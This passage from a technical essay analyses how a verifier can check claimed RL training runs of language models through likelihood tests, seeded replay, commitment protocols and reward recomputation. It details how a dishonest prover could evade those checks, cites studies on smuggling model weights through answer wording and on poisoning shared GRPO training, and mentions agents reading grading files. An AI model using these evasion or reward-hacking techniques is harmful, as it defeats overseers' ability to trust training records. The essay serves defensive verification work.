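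Likelihood tests add little computation for a verifier of a proof of learning, because redoing a GRPO update already requires computing the token probabilities, including those under an older policy if that policy generated the rollouts. The verifier could also test rollouts from steps it does not redo, which would take about one forward pass per token.

### Why a short edit is hard to find

Suppose a rollout has 1,000 tokens, and the natural log of each token's probability under the policy that generated it has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If we treat the tokens as independent, the rollout's total log-probability has a mean of −300 and a standard deviation of $0.8 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 25.3$.

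Suppose someone replaces five neighbouring tokens with others that each have a log-probability of −5 (a probability of about 0.7%). The total log-probability falls by 5 × 4.7 = 23.5 on average.

| Part of the text | Expected total | Standard deviation | Change from the edit | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rollout, 1,000 tokens | −300 | 25.3 | −23.5 | 0.9 |
| Window of 50 tokens around the edit | −15 | 5.7 | −23.5 | 4.2 |

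About 18% of honest rollouts have a total at least this low, so a test on the whole rollout would miss the edit. The edit is obvious in the 50-token window. The 10th percentile is also more sensitive to the edit in the window. In the whole rollout it depends on roughly the 100th least likely token, so five altered tokens barely change it. In the window it depends on about the fifth least likely token, so five altered tokens can determine it.

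Checking short windows also produces more false alarms. Log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, so a mean of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8 implies that most are close to zero and a few are very low. A gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has this shape, and under it about 1 in 1,000 honest windows would be as low as the edited one. If the window totals followed a normal distribution, the rate would be only about 1 in 60,000. A rollout contains 20 separate windows, so at the gamma rate about 2% of honest rollouts would have at least one window this low. In a run with 5.3 million rollouts, like R1-Zero's, that would mean more than 100,000 false alarms.

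A verifier should therefore compare the number of alarms with the number expected from honest sampling, and not treat each alarm as proof. Combining many rollouts also helps it detect edits that are too small to notice in individual rollouts. If the prover makes the same kind of edit in all 512 rollouts of a batch, the combined total falls by 21 standard deviations, although each rollout looks normal. If the prover edits only five of the 512, the total falls by 0.2 standard deviations, so the verifier has to find the individual edited windows.

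An even smaller edit, a single altered token with a log-probability of −5, lowers the total of its window by only 0.8 standard deviations. Under the same gamma distribution, every honest rollout has about five tokens at least that improbable. A verifier therefore cannot distinguish such an edit from chance by likelihood alone, even if it changes something important, such as a digit in a final answer.

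### Text that is too probable

A dishonest prover might try to pass a likelihood test by choosing only text to which the policy assigns very high probability. A test that looks only for low probabilities, like grail's, would accept such text. But real samples contain a predictable number of less likely tokens, so text without them is also suspicious.

The verifier can calculate what to expect because the checkpoint gives the probability of every possible token at each position. If $x_t$ is the token that appears and $p_t$ the policy's distribution at that position, the verifier can compute

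$$T = \sum_t \left( \log p_t(x_t) + H_t \right), \qquad H_t = -\sum_x p_t(x) \log p_t(x)$$

The entropy $H_t$ measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. For genuine samples, each term in the first sum averages zero whatever text came before, so $T$ should be close to zero. This comparison also removes much of the variation between easy and hard prompts, and unlike the example above, it does not assume that tokens are independent.

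If the policy always chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a genuine sample has an average log-probability of −0.325 per token. A text with the likelier token at every position has an average of −0.105. Over 1,000 tokens the difference is 220, or about 10.5 standard deviations, so the verifier would reject the text for being too probable.

Fabricated text would need about the right mix of likely and unlikely tokens, both overall and in each part. A capable forger could probably arrange that for a short passage. It would be harder to get a large body of copied or human text to match, because its author did not write with the policy's probabilities in mind.

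### When honest rollouts look wrong

All these tests require the verifier to know exactly how the prover sampled. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. A verifier that assumed a temperature of 1 would see too many unlikely tokens and reject an honest rollout.

Grail had a fault of this kind. Its distribution test used the model's raw probabilities, so honest rollouts with unusual sampling settings consistently failed. The April 2026 version first applies the declared temperature and the penalty for repeated words, but still leaves out the settings that forbid all but the most likely tokens. Rounding can make a token near the cut-off permitted on one machine and forbidden on the other, and erfanMhi reports mismatches of roughly 30% to 75% for these settings.

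A dishonest prover could exploit the same dependence if it could choose its sampling settings afterwards, because declaring a high temperature makes improbable text look ordinary. False learning rates defeated the original proof-of-learning protocol in a similar way. In grail, the trainer publishes the sampling settings with each checkpoint, and workers must use them. In a proof of learning, the prover would have to commit to its settings before sampling.

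Software that speeds up sampling can change the output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, separates methods that leave the results identical from those that approximate them. For approximate methods, it recommends also checking whether the policy that generated the rollouts is still the one in training. A prover that samples at lower precision for speed may be honest, but its rollouts come from a slightly different model. If the transcript records the sampling method, the verifier can use the same one.

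Even without deliberate approximations, the sampling and training software may produce different results. Jaghouar and colleagues found the log-probabilities from their sampling software too unstable to use and recalculated them on the training cluster. Grail's guide warns workers that honest sketches will diverge from the validator's if the two use different implementations of attention, one of the model's main operations. The guide and erfanMhi's summary differ on which implementation is required, but both say workers and validators must use the same one.

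Honest runs also use rollouts from older policies. INTELLECT-2 trained on rollouts that were at least two steps old because sending 62 GB of new weights to the workers took 14 minutes on average. Grail used rollouts up to eight updates old. A rollout that resumes after an update contains segments from several policies. A verifier that tests such a rollout against only the latest checkpoint has to tolerate larger differences, which a dishonest prover can exploit. *RollVerify* measures the difference as the average relative change in a token's probability between the policy that wrote it and the current one. For resumed rollouts without any filtering, the average was 1.7% for a model with 8 billion weights and 2.5% for one with 4 billion. The verifier can avoid much of this extra tolerance by testing each token against the checkpoint that the transcript names for it.

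### Sources that closely resemble the policy

The verifier might also want to know which of several neighbouring checkpoints produced a rollout. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, state that grail's fingerprints prevent workers from using outdated or modified checkpoints. Their measurements suggest that this is difficult when the outdated checkpoint is recent. In the 16-bit format used for sampling, about 99% of the weights stayed exactly the same from one update to the next, and more than 98% were still the same after eight updates.

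The probabilities also change little. The average changes of 1.7% and 2.5% in *RollVerify* are far below the 10% that grail's probability check allows. The comparison is rough because the models and exact measures differ, but it suggests that a rollout from a policy a few updates old would pass the check.

A verifier that has both checkpoints can do better by comparing the probabilities they assign to the text. If token probabilities differ by 2% on average, each token adds at least about 0.0002 to the expected difference in log-likelihood. For one rollout of 1,000 tokens, the expected difference is 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the result is mostly chance. For a batch of 512 such rollouts, it is about 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. The verifier could then identify the right checkpoint with confidence, provided that rounding errors do not bias the comparison.

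This comparison requires a specific alternative model. The verifier can use the logged checkpoints, but a prover that wants to hide something may sample from a model that is not in the record, such as a copy of the policy trained a little further on undeclared text. The verifier can then only check whether the rollouts fit the logged policy, which is a weaker test than choosing between two known models.

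Singh discusses a similar case, in which a small model has learned to imitate a larger one closely. Singh considers the two models equivalent in behaviour on the tested prompts if their outputs are statistically indistinguishable. This equivalence may satisfy a customer who pays for answers. In training, too, rollouts drawn from exactly the same distribution would have the same average effect on the policy, whichever model produced them.

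Small differences between the logged policy and the one that produced the rollouts are hard to detect because a single batch does not reveal them. A prover could generate rollouts with a modified copy that mentions a certain product slightly more often, and so gradually shift the logged policy. Likelihood tests limit how fast a prover can do this, but they cannot rule it out as long as the prover controls the random choices in sampling.

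## What does a verifier gain by setting the random seeds?

If the verifier supplies the seeds for sampling, it can work out which token the policy should have chosen at almost every position. It can then detect text from another source within a few hundred tokens, even if that source has exactly the same probabilities as the policy. Seeds can also stop a prover from generating many samples and declaring only those it likes, if the prover commits to its checkpoint before receiving the seeds and accounts for every sample. INTELLECT-2 used a much simpler version of this idea, which fixed only the choice of prompts.

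### From a plausible token to the expected one

If the verifier does not know the seed, the prover can attribute any improbable token to chance, because every token has some probability of being sampled unless the sampling settings exclude it. Likelihood tests can therefore show that improbable tokens appear too often, but they cannot prove that an individual rollout was not sampled from the model.

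Sampling software does not really leave anything to chance, however. It computes pseudo-random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Many programs, including the widely used vLLM, turn these numbers into a choice of token with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the policy computes a score $\ell_i$, called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. The sampler takes a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, converts it into noise $g_i$, and chooses the token with the highest sum:

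$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad t = \arg\max_i \, (\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Over many seeds, each token wins exactly as often as its probability at that temperature requires.

Suppose the policy samples the first token of its answer to "What is 17 × 6?" from only three candidates, at a temperature of 1. The logarithms of the candidates' probabilities can serve as logits.

| Token | Probability | Logit | Random number | Noise | Sum |
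|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| 96 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.80 | 1.50 | −0.11 |
| 112 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.55 | 0.51 | −1.79 |

With this seed, the policy answers 96. A prover that wanted a correct answer in its record could write 102 instead and pass a likelihood test, because the policy gives 102 a probability of 70%. A verifier that knows the seed can see that the policy did not produce 102.

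Rounding differences between processors change the logits slightly, but not enough to change the choice here, because token 96 leads by 0.43. If its random number had been 0.71 instead of 0.80, it would have led by only 0.004, and another processor might have chosen token 102. So the verifier expects a single output for a given checkpoint, prompt and seed, except where two tokens are nearly tied.

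A policy that always picks its most probable token would need no seed. But all 16 answers in a GRPO group would then be practically identical and get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

### How many tokens reveal a deviation

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turned this idea into a test called Token-DiFR. The verifier runs the model over the finished text, regenerates the noise from the seed, and measures how far each declared token $t^*$ falls short of the winner:

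$$\delta = \max_i \, (\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

In the example above, $\delta$ is 0 for 96, 0.43 for 102 and 1.68 for 112. The verifier caps very large values, averages over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs. It calculates $\delta$ at each position from the declared text before that position, so a near-tie that resolves differently does not affect the comparison at later positions.

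Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They generated hundreds of thousands of tokens in each configuration, first with honest setups on different processors and then with one setting changed. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. A value of 1 means the test separated honest from altered batches perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. The values cover only thresholds at which the test wrongly flags at most 1% of honest batches.

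| What changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate results (the cache) in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

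The verifier could not detect the small change in temperature from the average score when it also had to allow for different types of processor. When the verifier used the same processors and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

The first row matters most for a proof of learning. These texts came from the right model with the right settings, so no likelihood test could have distinguished them from honest texts. They still matched the verifier's choices on 76% to 85% of tokens, depending on the model, because most tokens are nearly certain regardless of the noise. Honest texts usually matched on more than 98%, and the difference was clear within 100 to 300 tokens.

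A prover could also apply the correct seed to a slightly modified copy of the policy. The copy would choose the same token as the policy at most positions, so the verifier would need more text to detect the difference, as with the 8-bit cache. But the seed also limits what the prover gains, because wherever the two models choose the same token, the text is what the policy would have written.

Seeds also help the verifier detect short edits. A likelihood test cannot distinguish a single altered token with a log-probability of −5 from an ordinary unlikely one. In a seeded check, the altered token would fall short of the winning token by about 5 on average. In the honest data for Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 100,000 fell short by more than 4.3. That figure leaves out the 0.04% of honest tokens that the verifier's sampler excluded because its settings allow only the most likely tokens.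 A run that sampled without such cut-offs would avoid this source of false alarms.

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a provider that used 4-bit weights and lowered the temperature until the average log-probability of its output matched that of an honest provider's output. A test based on this average then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

### How much freedom remains

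A companion study, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), measured how many different texts a seeded check would accept. The attacker in this study controls a company's servers and smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in the wording of the model's answers. Every choice between tokens the check would accept can carry part of the hidden message.

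In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens were branching points, where rounding noise left more than one acceptable choice. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of tokens. A theft that would have taken one day without the check would take more than 200 days with it.

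The same figures allow a rough estimate of a prover's freedom. If the prover can choose between two tokens at 2% of positions, it has 20 such choices in a rollout of 1,000 tokens. That is 20 bits of freedom, or about a million acceptable versions. Without a seed, the prover has about 390 bits, judging by the average log-probability that Karvonen and colleagues measured for this model, so the seed removes about 95% of the prover's freedom.

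A million versions could still be enough to find one with a particular feature, because a different token at a branching point can lead to a different continuation. The prover would have to generate these versions, and a verifier could look for batches in which the declared tokens differ unusually often from the ones the verifier would choose. Rinberg and colleagues suggest settling near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The rule needs a cut-off for what counts as a near-tie, and tokens close to the cut-off would remain ambiguous. Software that gives identical results on all processors, like Gensyn's, would remove the ambiguity.

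These numbers come from ordinary chat prompts. Rinberg and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could find prompts with many more branching points. A prover that chooses its own prompts might try to find such prompts.

### Genuine samples chosen for their content

If the prover chooses the seeds, it can still select which answers to declare. For example, it can generate 16 answers with 16 seeds and declare only the one it prefers. The verifier's replay will match that answer exactly, and the answer will also pass the fingerprint and likelihood tests because the policy did generate it.

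The trace that selection leaves in the text is weak. Suppose the prover draws $n$ samples and keeps the one that scores highest by some private standard. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the distribution of selected texts measures how much evidence of selection an average selected text contains, for a verifier that knows the standard. Many papers had treated a simple formula for this divergence as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit:

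$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ the limit is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.8 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Evidence of this strength makes the odds that the prover selected the text about six times higher.

The true value is close to the limit when every text is very improbable, as is the case for long rollouts. Beirami and colleagues show that the two differ by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the probability of the most likely text. The trace can be much weaker for short answers. If the policy has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many samples the prover draws.

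The limit applies to the whole rollout, whatever its length, so it averages 0.0018 nats per token in a 1,000-token rollout. A likelihood test has almost no chance of detecting a difference this small. If we treat tokens as independent, the total log-probability of an honest 1,000-token rollout from Llama 3.1 8B has a standard deviation of about 29 nats. If the prover selects rollouts by a standard unrelated to their probability, selection does not shift this total.

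A verifier that guesses the standard the prover used to select rollouts is in a much better position, because the evidence adds up across rollouts. For a batch of 512 rollouts, each the best of 16, the evidence totals about 940 nats. An honest prover would also clear itself quickly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of $n - 1 - \ln n$ for the divergence in the other direction. For $n = 16$ this is 12.2 nats, so each honest rollout can provide strong evidence that the prover did not keep only the best of 16.

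If the verifier suspects that a prover favours answers that praise a certain company, for example, it can sample its own answers from the logged checkpoint and compare how often such praise appears in them and in the prover's data. But a prover could select for something nobody thinks to test, such as a rare turn of phrase. The verifier needs a way to rule out undeclared selection, whatever the prover selects for.

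### Honest runs discard samples too

The verifier cannot forbid provers to discard samples, because honest training routinely discards them. Templar Research reports that grail-v0 generates three to four times more rollouts than its trainer can use. The trainer drops every group in which all rollouts have the same reward. It then ranks the remaining groups by a score that combines the reward per token with the variation in advantages, and keeps the top fraction.

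INTELLECT-2 also left out groups with uniform rewards. This filter alone can remove a large share of the samples. If a policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers will be right in 44% of groups.

A gap between the number of samples drawn and the number used is therefore no sign of cheating. But the prover could cheat by choosing the filter after reading the samples. Even grail's ranking leaves some choices open, such as how to weigh the two parts of the score and how many groups to keep, and a prover could adjust these to favour certain texts. If the prover has to declare the filter before reading the samples, the verifier can apply the same rule to the same samples and inspect it for bias, such as favouring praise for one company.

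### The order of commitment and seed

A protocol that closes these gaps has four steps for each round of sampling:

1. The prover commits to the checkpoint, the prompts, the sampling settings and the filter, along with either the number of samples per prompt or a rule for when to stop.
2. The verifier issues a random value. Both sides use it to calculate a separate seed for each sample, for instance by hashing it with the number of the training step, the prompt and the sample.
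3. The prover generates the samples and logs all of them, including those it will not use.
4. The prover applies the declared filter, which must be deterministic so that the verifier can repeat it.

The order of the first two steps matters because many slightly different checkpoints pass the verification threshold. A prover that knew the seed in advance could search for one that produces the texts it wants with that seed. The verifier must also issue only one random value per round. Otherwise the prover could submit several checkpoints and continue with the one whose seeds gave the best results.

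A prover could also claim a crash and ask for a new seed whenever it disliked the samples. Rinberg and colleagues require retries to be limited in number and open to audit. Restarting with the original seed is even safer, because it produces the same samples, apart from near-ties.

Numbering the samples lets the verifier detect omissions. If the prover declared 16 samples for a prompt but logged 15, the verifier knows that one is missing and has the seed to generate it. However, the regenerated sample may not match the missing one. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.6% of honest tokens differed from the verifier's choice, so a regenerated text would typically start to diverge after about 160 tokens. The verifier should therefore treat a missing sample as a failure and not try to reconstruct it.

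The protocol adds little work for an honest prover. R1-Zero's trainers made 16 updates for each round of sampling, so a run of 10,400 steps would need only 650 random values. Logging the unused samples also takes little space. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes as much space as 3.5 million rollouts of 1,000 tokens at four bytes per token.

The verifier also needs random numbers to decide which parts of the record to check, and the prover must learn these much later. *SciCheck* points out that if the verifier gradually reveals a fixed number of choices during the run, then once the prover has seen them all, it knows that nobody will check the rest and can fabricate it without risk. The prover must therefore commit to the whole run before seeing any of the choices, or the verifier must decide about each segment independently, so that the prover can't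 predict later choices from earlier ones. Sampling seeds must come from a separate source because the prover needs them during the run.

Resuming a rollout under a later policy, as in *RollVerify*, speeds up training but complicates the replay. If the rollout kept its original seed, the prover would already know the seed when it committed to the later checkpoint, so each new segment needs a new seed.

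In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens at once and the policy accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested their method with speculative decoding, but they outline an extension in which the prover records how each token was produced so that the verifier can repeat the right calculation.

Rinberg and colleagues mention a simpler problem. Some programs skip the random draw when only one token is allowed, so the two sides may then use different random numbers for later tokens. Calculating the noise separately for each position in the text avoids this.

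### INTELLECT-2's rule for assigning prompts

INTELLECT-2 used seeds to stop its anonymous workers from choosing easy problems or ones they had already solved. Jaghouar and colleagues give the rule for the seed that determined a worker's prompts:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{number of submissions for this step}$$

A worker with the address 4,711 (real addresses are much longer) that had already made three submissions in step 20 would get the seed 4,711 × 20 + 3 = 94,223. The validators repeated the calculation and checked that the worker had used the right prompts.

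The rule fixes only the prompts, not the random choices made in generating the answers, so a worker could still generate extra answers to an assigned prompt and submit the ones it preferred.

The rule works against individual workers because other parties control or record most of its inputs. A worker registers its address on a shared ledger, and the trusted training cluster sets the step. The worker can affect the number of submissions, but the system counts them and the validators can reject bad ones.

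A prover that runs the whole system controls all three inputs to the rule. It can create new addresses until the rule assigns the prompts it wants, raise the submission count with entries it later discards, or decide how many steps to run. Since none of the inputs is random, it can calculate all future assignments before training begins. The verifier could still confirm that the prompts follow the rule, but the prover could have chosen them anyway.

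The verifier could restore the rule's purpose by replacing the address with a random value, issued only after the prover has committed to the checkpoint and the list of prompts. The prover could not then choose among the prompts on the list, although it may have written the list itself.

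## What if the prover also writes the tasks and the rewards?

A prover that writes its own tasks can shape what its model learns without faking any rollouts. The prompt can largely determine the answer, even when the policy samples every token as it should, with seeds from the verifier. The rewards then determine which answers the training reinforces. A verifier can recompute many rewards, such as those from answer-checking rules and unit tests, but it must also know where the tasks came from or read them itself. Even a correct reward depends only on the part of the text that the reward program examines, often just the final answer.

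### How a prompt can dictate an honest sample

If a prompt asks the policy to copy out a passage from a banned manual, the policy gives every token of the copy a probability close to 1. The rollout passes the fingerprint, the likelihood test and the seeded check, because the policy did write it. But copying teaches the model little, because the update hardly reinforces tokens that were already almost certain.

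A prompt that only nudges the policy is more useful to a dishonest prover. Suppose the policy praises a certain company in one of 10,000 answers. A group of 16 rollouts then contains such an answer about 0.16% of the time, so a reward for praise would almost never reinforce anything. If the prompt suggests mentioning the company and the policy then praises it half the time, almost every group contains answers with and without praise. The reward then pushes towards praise at almost every step, even though the samples are all genuine. Whether the model would still praise the company without the suggestion depends on how well the training generalises.

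The effect would be stronger if the prover sampled with the suggestion in the prompt and then trained without it, because the same tokens are less probable without the suggestion and so produce a larger update. A verifier can rule this out by running the seeded check on exactly the text that precedes the rollout in the update.

If the suggestion stays in the prompt, nothing in the transcript is false, and the verifier has to read the prompts to find it. This is less work than reading the rollouts. For example, R1-Zero's training used at most 332,800 different questions, a sixteenth of the number of rollouts, and a capable model could read all the questions. Reading is less likely to catch a bias that shows only across many prompts, such as a thousand history questions whose accepted answers all favour one side. The verifier could avoid the problem by requiring prompts from a public dataset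 that the prover names before the run, or by supplying the prompts itself.

The prover might also train on prompts that it never declares. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* compares the finished model's token probabilities with those of a reference checkpoint to look for traces of given prompts. The auditor needs no training logs, but in the main experiments it has labelled examples of the same kind of task. The auditor also needs the suspected prompts, so the method might reveal training on a known benchmark but not on questions that only the prover has seen.

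When an agent uses tools, the tools' replies act as further prompts. The loss mask keeps the policy from learning to write these replies, but the policy still reads each one before it chooses its next tokens. A suggestion in an error message or a web page can therefore steer a rollout, just as a suggestion in the original question can, so the verifier has to check the replies too.

### Rewards and replies that a verifier can recompute

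If a fixed rule determines the reward, the verifier can recompute it by running the same program on the same text. Templar Research's validators do this for the rollouts they sample and also confirm that each worker answered its assigned prompt.

A weaker check is to set limits on the reported values. In INTELLECT-2, workers tested generated code on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe checking that reported rewards and advantages fall within set bounds. If one rollout in a group of 16 is right and rewards are 0 or 1, its advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, the largest value possible. The verifier can therefore reject a reported advantage of 10, but it cannot use a bound to detect a reward changed from 0 to 1.

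Unit tests are programs that check whether code behaves as it should, and rerunning them usually gives the same verdict. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 archived verdicts on changes that coding agents had made to software. Three reruns under the same conditions disagreed with one another in only two cases. In another 23 cases (1.19%), the reruns agreed with one another but not with the archive:

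- Nine involved tests that fetch something from the internet, which the isolated reruns could not reach.
- Seven followed a change to the list of required tests.
- Seven had no known cause and did not recur on a second machine.

Using rebuilt copies of the test environments changed 16 verdicts (0.83%).

Even one such mismatch affects a whole GRPO group. If four of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73. If the verifier's rerun marks a fifth rollout correct, that advantage falls to 1.48, and the other rollouts' advantages change too. A verifier that used its own rewards in the update could therefore reject an honest record. The verifier should instead redo the update with the logged rewards and separately compare those rewards with its own, allowing for a normal rate of mismatches.

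A dishonest prover could exploit this allowance. At a rate of 1.19%, a step with 512 rollouts would have about six mismatches, though the mismatches in the study clustered in four tasks. The verifier should therefore also check which rollouts gain reward from the mismatches. If mismatches keep raising the reward of answers that mention the same company, chance is unlikely to explain them.

Developers can reduce the mismatches by discarding unstable tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a coding agent on 3,472 tasks that had passed a filter based on three reruns. Developers can also cut off internet access and package the software that the tests need, but packaging can make a reward consistently wrong. Ding and colleagues rebuilt one such package from the software used by the reference solutions. On tasks chosen as likely to cause trouble, tests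 run with this package rejected six of 15 solutions that the official tests had accepted. A verifier that reran the tests with the same package would confirm the wrong rewards.

A simulated environment gives reproducible replies if the developer controls every source of randomness. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for defending computer networks, derives all random choices from a seed and takes its log timestamps from a simulated clock. Observations and rewards then repeat bit for bit, and a hash of everything observable reveals any change.

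*Davinci-Tool* (2026), a system that generates training tasks for tool use, accepts a replay of a task that modifies data if the final state matches the recorded one. This check suits its purpose of filtering out broken examples, but it would be too weak against a dishonest prover. A false error message halfway through can steer the policy without changing the final state, so the verifier needs to compare every reply with the recorded one.

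### Feedback that no rerun will reproduce

Live websites change between the training run and the check. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents on the open web, reports frequent layout changes, pop-ups, defences against automation, network errors and pages that load differently each time. A verifier that repeated the same clicks a month later could see different pages even if the prover was honest.

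Recording the traffic solves part of the problem. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) saved websites' responses and replayed them to the agent offline. When matching requests to the recording, its software ignores details that differ on each visit, such as timestamps and session codes. The team kept 15,600 recorded environments with their tasks. A verifier could replay rollouts from such recordings exactly, but the prover made the recordings and could have edited them. To confirm what a website sent, the verifier would need a copy that someone else saved at about the same time.

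Kar and colleagues used GPT-4o, a commercial model, to judge whether the agent had completed its task, and based the rewards on those judgements. GPT-4o agreed with human judges 88% of the time. The verifier can repeat such judgements only while the model's provider still offers the same version. If the judge's weights are available, the verifier can rerun it with the logged settings and seed, as it would the policy.

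Requiring rewards that code alone can compute would avoid this difficulty, but it could make training less effective. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared rewards from code with rewards from a language model that also saw the code's findings. A model with 4 billion weights scored 55.7 on a function-calling benchmark when trained with the code's rewards and 64.5 when trained with the language model's.

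Human ratings are even harder to check, because the verifier can only ask another person, or the same person on another day. The prover can have each rater sign their ratings, which makes the ratings harder to invent later. The verifier can also have its own raters score a random sample and compare the averages. This could expose a consistent bias, but a single false rating would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

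If the prover did not save a simulator, the verifier cannot rerun it and must trust the logged replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends packaging an environment with all its software in a single image, identifying the image by its hash and logging every seed. It recommends this to make benchmarks reliable, but a proof of learning needs the same files.

### What committing to the environment code adds

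If the prover publishes the hash of an environment before training, it can't later rewrite the reward rule to suit the rollouts it already has. The verifier then knows which program should have produced each reward and reply. But the hash does not show that the program works or that its author meant well. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks in unchecked websites written by language models could be completed within a set number of steps. The program might also give extra reward for a particular phrase, and every rerun would reproduce that reward.

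Someone therefore has to inspect the code and what it rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how a developer audited its own reinforcement learning across 147 environments. Every one to three days, the team examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs such as attempts to read the grading files. It also searched for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer earned credit. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, the team reconstructed the graded work and checked what it did. The team was looking for agents that exploit the grader, but examining the highest-scoring sessions should also help to find a reward rule with a hidden preference.

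Inspection becomes easier if the task and its reward come from a mathematical problem that the prover did not choose. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, generated 3,300 environments in this way, at a cost of one to three cents each. Their system first draws the numbers for a standard problem, such as managing a warehouse's stock, and solves it with ordinary software. A language model then turns the problem into a scenario with tools for the agent to use. The reward depends on the agent's result $u$, the result $u_0$ of a simple default strategy and the best possible result $u^*$:

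$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}$$

The system limits $r$ to the range from 0 to 1. In one warehouse task, the default strategy earns 22.74 and the best possible plan earns 45.01, so an agent that earns 40 gets a reward of (40 − 22.74) / (45.01 − 22.74) ≈ 0.78. Both reference values exist before the agent sees the task, and no language model judges the result.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the environments behave consistently by taking ten from each of eight problem types and running three fixed strategies twice in each environment. In all 240 pairs, the two runs ended with the same result, and no result exceeded the calculated optimum. Three other problem types also have computable reference values, but the replay software does not cover them.

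Shen and colleagues designed the system for training and did not test it against a dishonest developer. For a proof of learning, the verifier could supply the random value that determines the numbers in each problem, so that the prover could not choose it. The language model that writes the scenario would still need checking, because the prover could have it add suggestions to the instructions. The method also works only for tasks with a computable solution, which excludes most writing and conversation.

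### What it costs to prove a reward model's score

When a neural network assigns the rewards, the simplest check is to run it again. The verifier needs only one pass over the text, then checks that the scores match within a tolerance for rounding. This requires access to the reward model's weights, which a company may want to keep secret.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) offers a cryptographic alternative. The owner of the reward model publishes a commitment to its weights and, for each score, produces a proof that the committed model computed the score under the declared numerical settings. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the full model or running it. The proof also identifies the request it belongs to. In their tests, a general proof of a neural network's calculation remained valid when the researchers swapped in another request, model commitment or configuration,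 but VRMaaS rejected every such substitution.

| Reward model | Text length | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 256 tokens | 49.8 seconds |
| 1 billion weights | 1,024 tokens | 94.3 seconds |
| 3 billion weights | 512 tokens | 122.9 seconds |
| 8 billion weights | 512 tokens | 206.1 seconds |

At 206.1 seconds per rollout, one machine would take about 35 years to prove the scores of 5.3 million rollouts, the number R1-Zero used. Proving a random 1% of them would take about four months. Checking a proof took between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds, so an auditor could check that sample in about three days.

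The proof covers a whole-number version of the reward model, whose scores differ slightly from those of the ordinary model. The two versions agreed on which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons, with the lowest agreement on the longest texts. For the proofs to match the rewards in the transcript, a prover would have to use the whole-number version throughout training, even if it later proved only a sample of the scores.

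The proof also begins only after the software has converted the text into numbers for the network. It does not establish that those numbers came from the declared prompt and rollout, so a prover could obtain a valid proof for a different text. Extending the proof to cover the conversion would close this gap. Liao and colleagues also state that a proof does not show whether the reward model is fair or easy to exploit. If the prover trained the reward model to prefer a certain slogan, the proof would confirm that the model gave the slogan a high score.

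### A correct answer can carry other text with it

*Hail to the Thief* provides the best evidence on what a reward leaves unchecked. In it, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen poisoned shared GRPO training, where several participants each train their own copy of a model and exchange rollouts to learn from. In most of the experiments, one participant in four was malicious and contributed 25% of the rollouts. The honest participants computed the rewards themselves.

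Both models had 1.5 billion weights. Qwen-2.5 solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote short Python programs to solve mathematical questions from OpenMathInstruct. Each update used 32 prompts with 12 rollouts per prompt, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was right and in the required place. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

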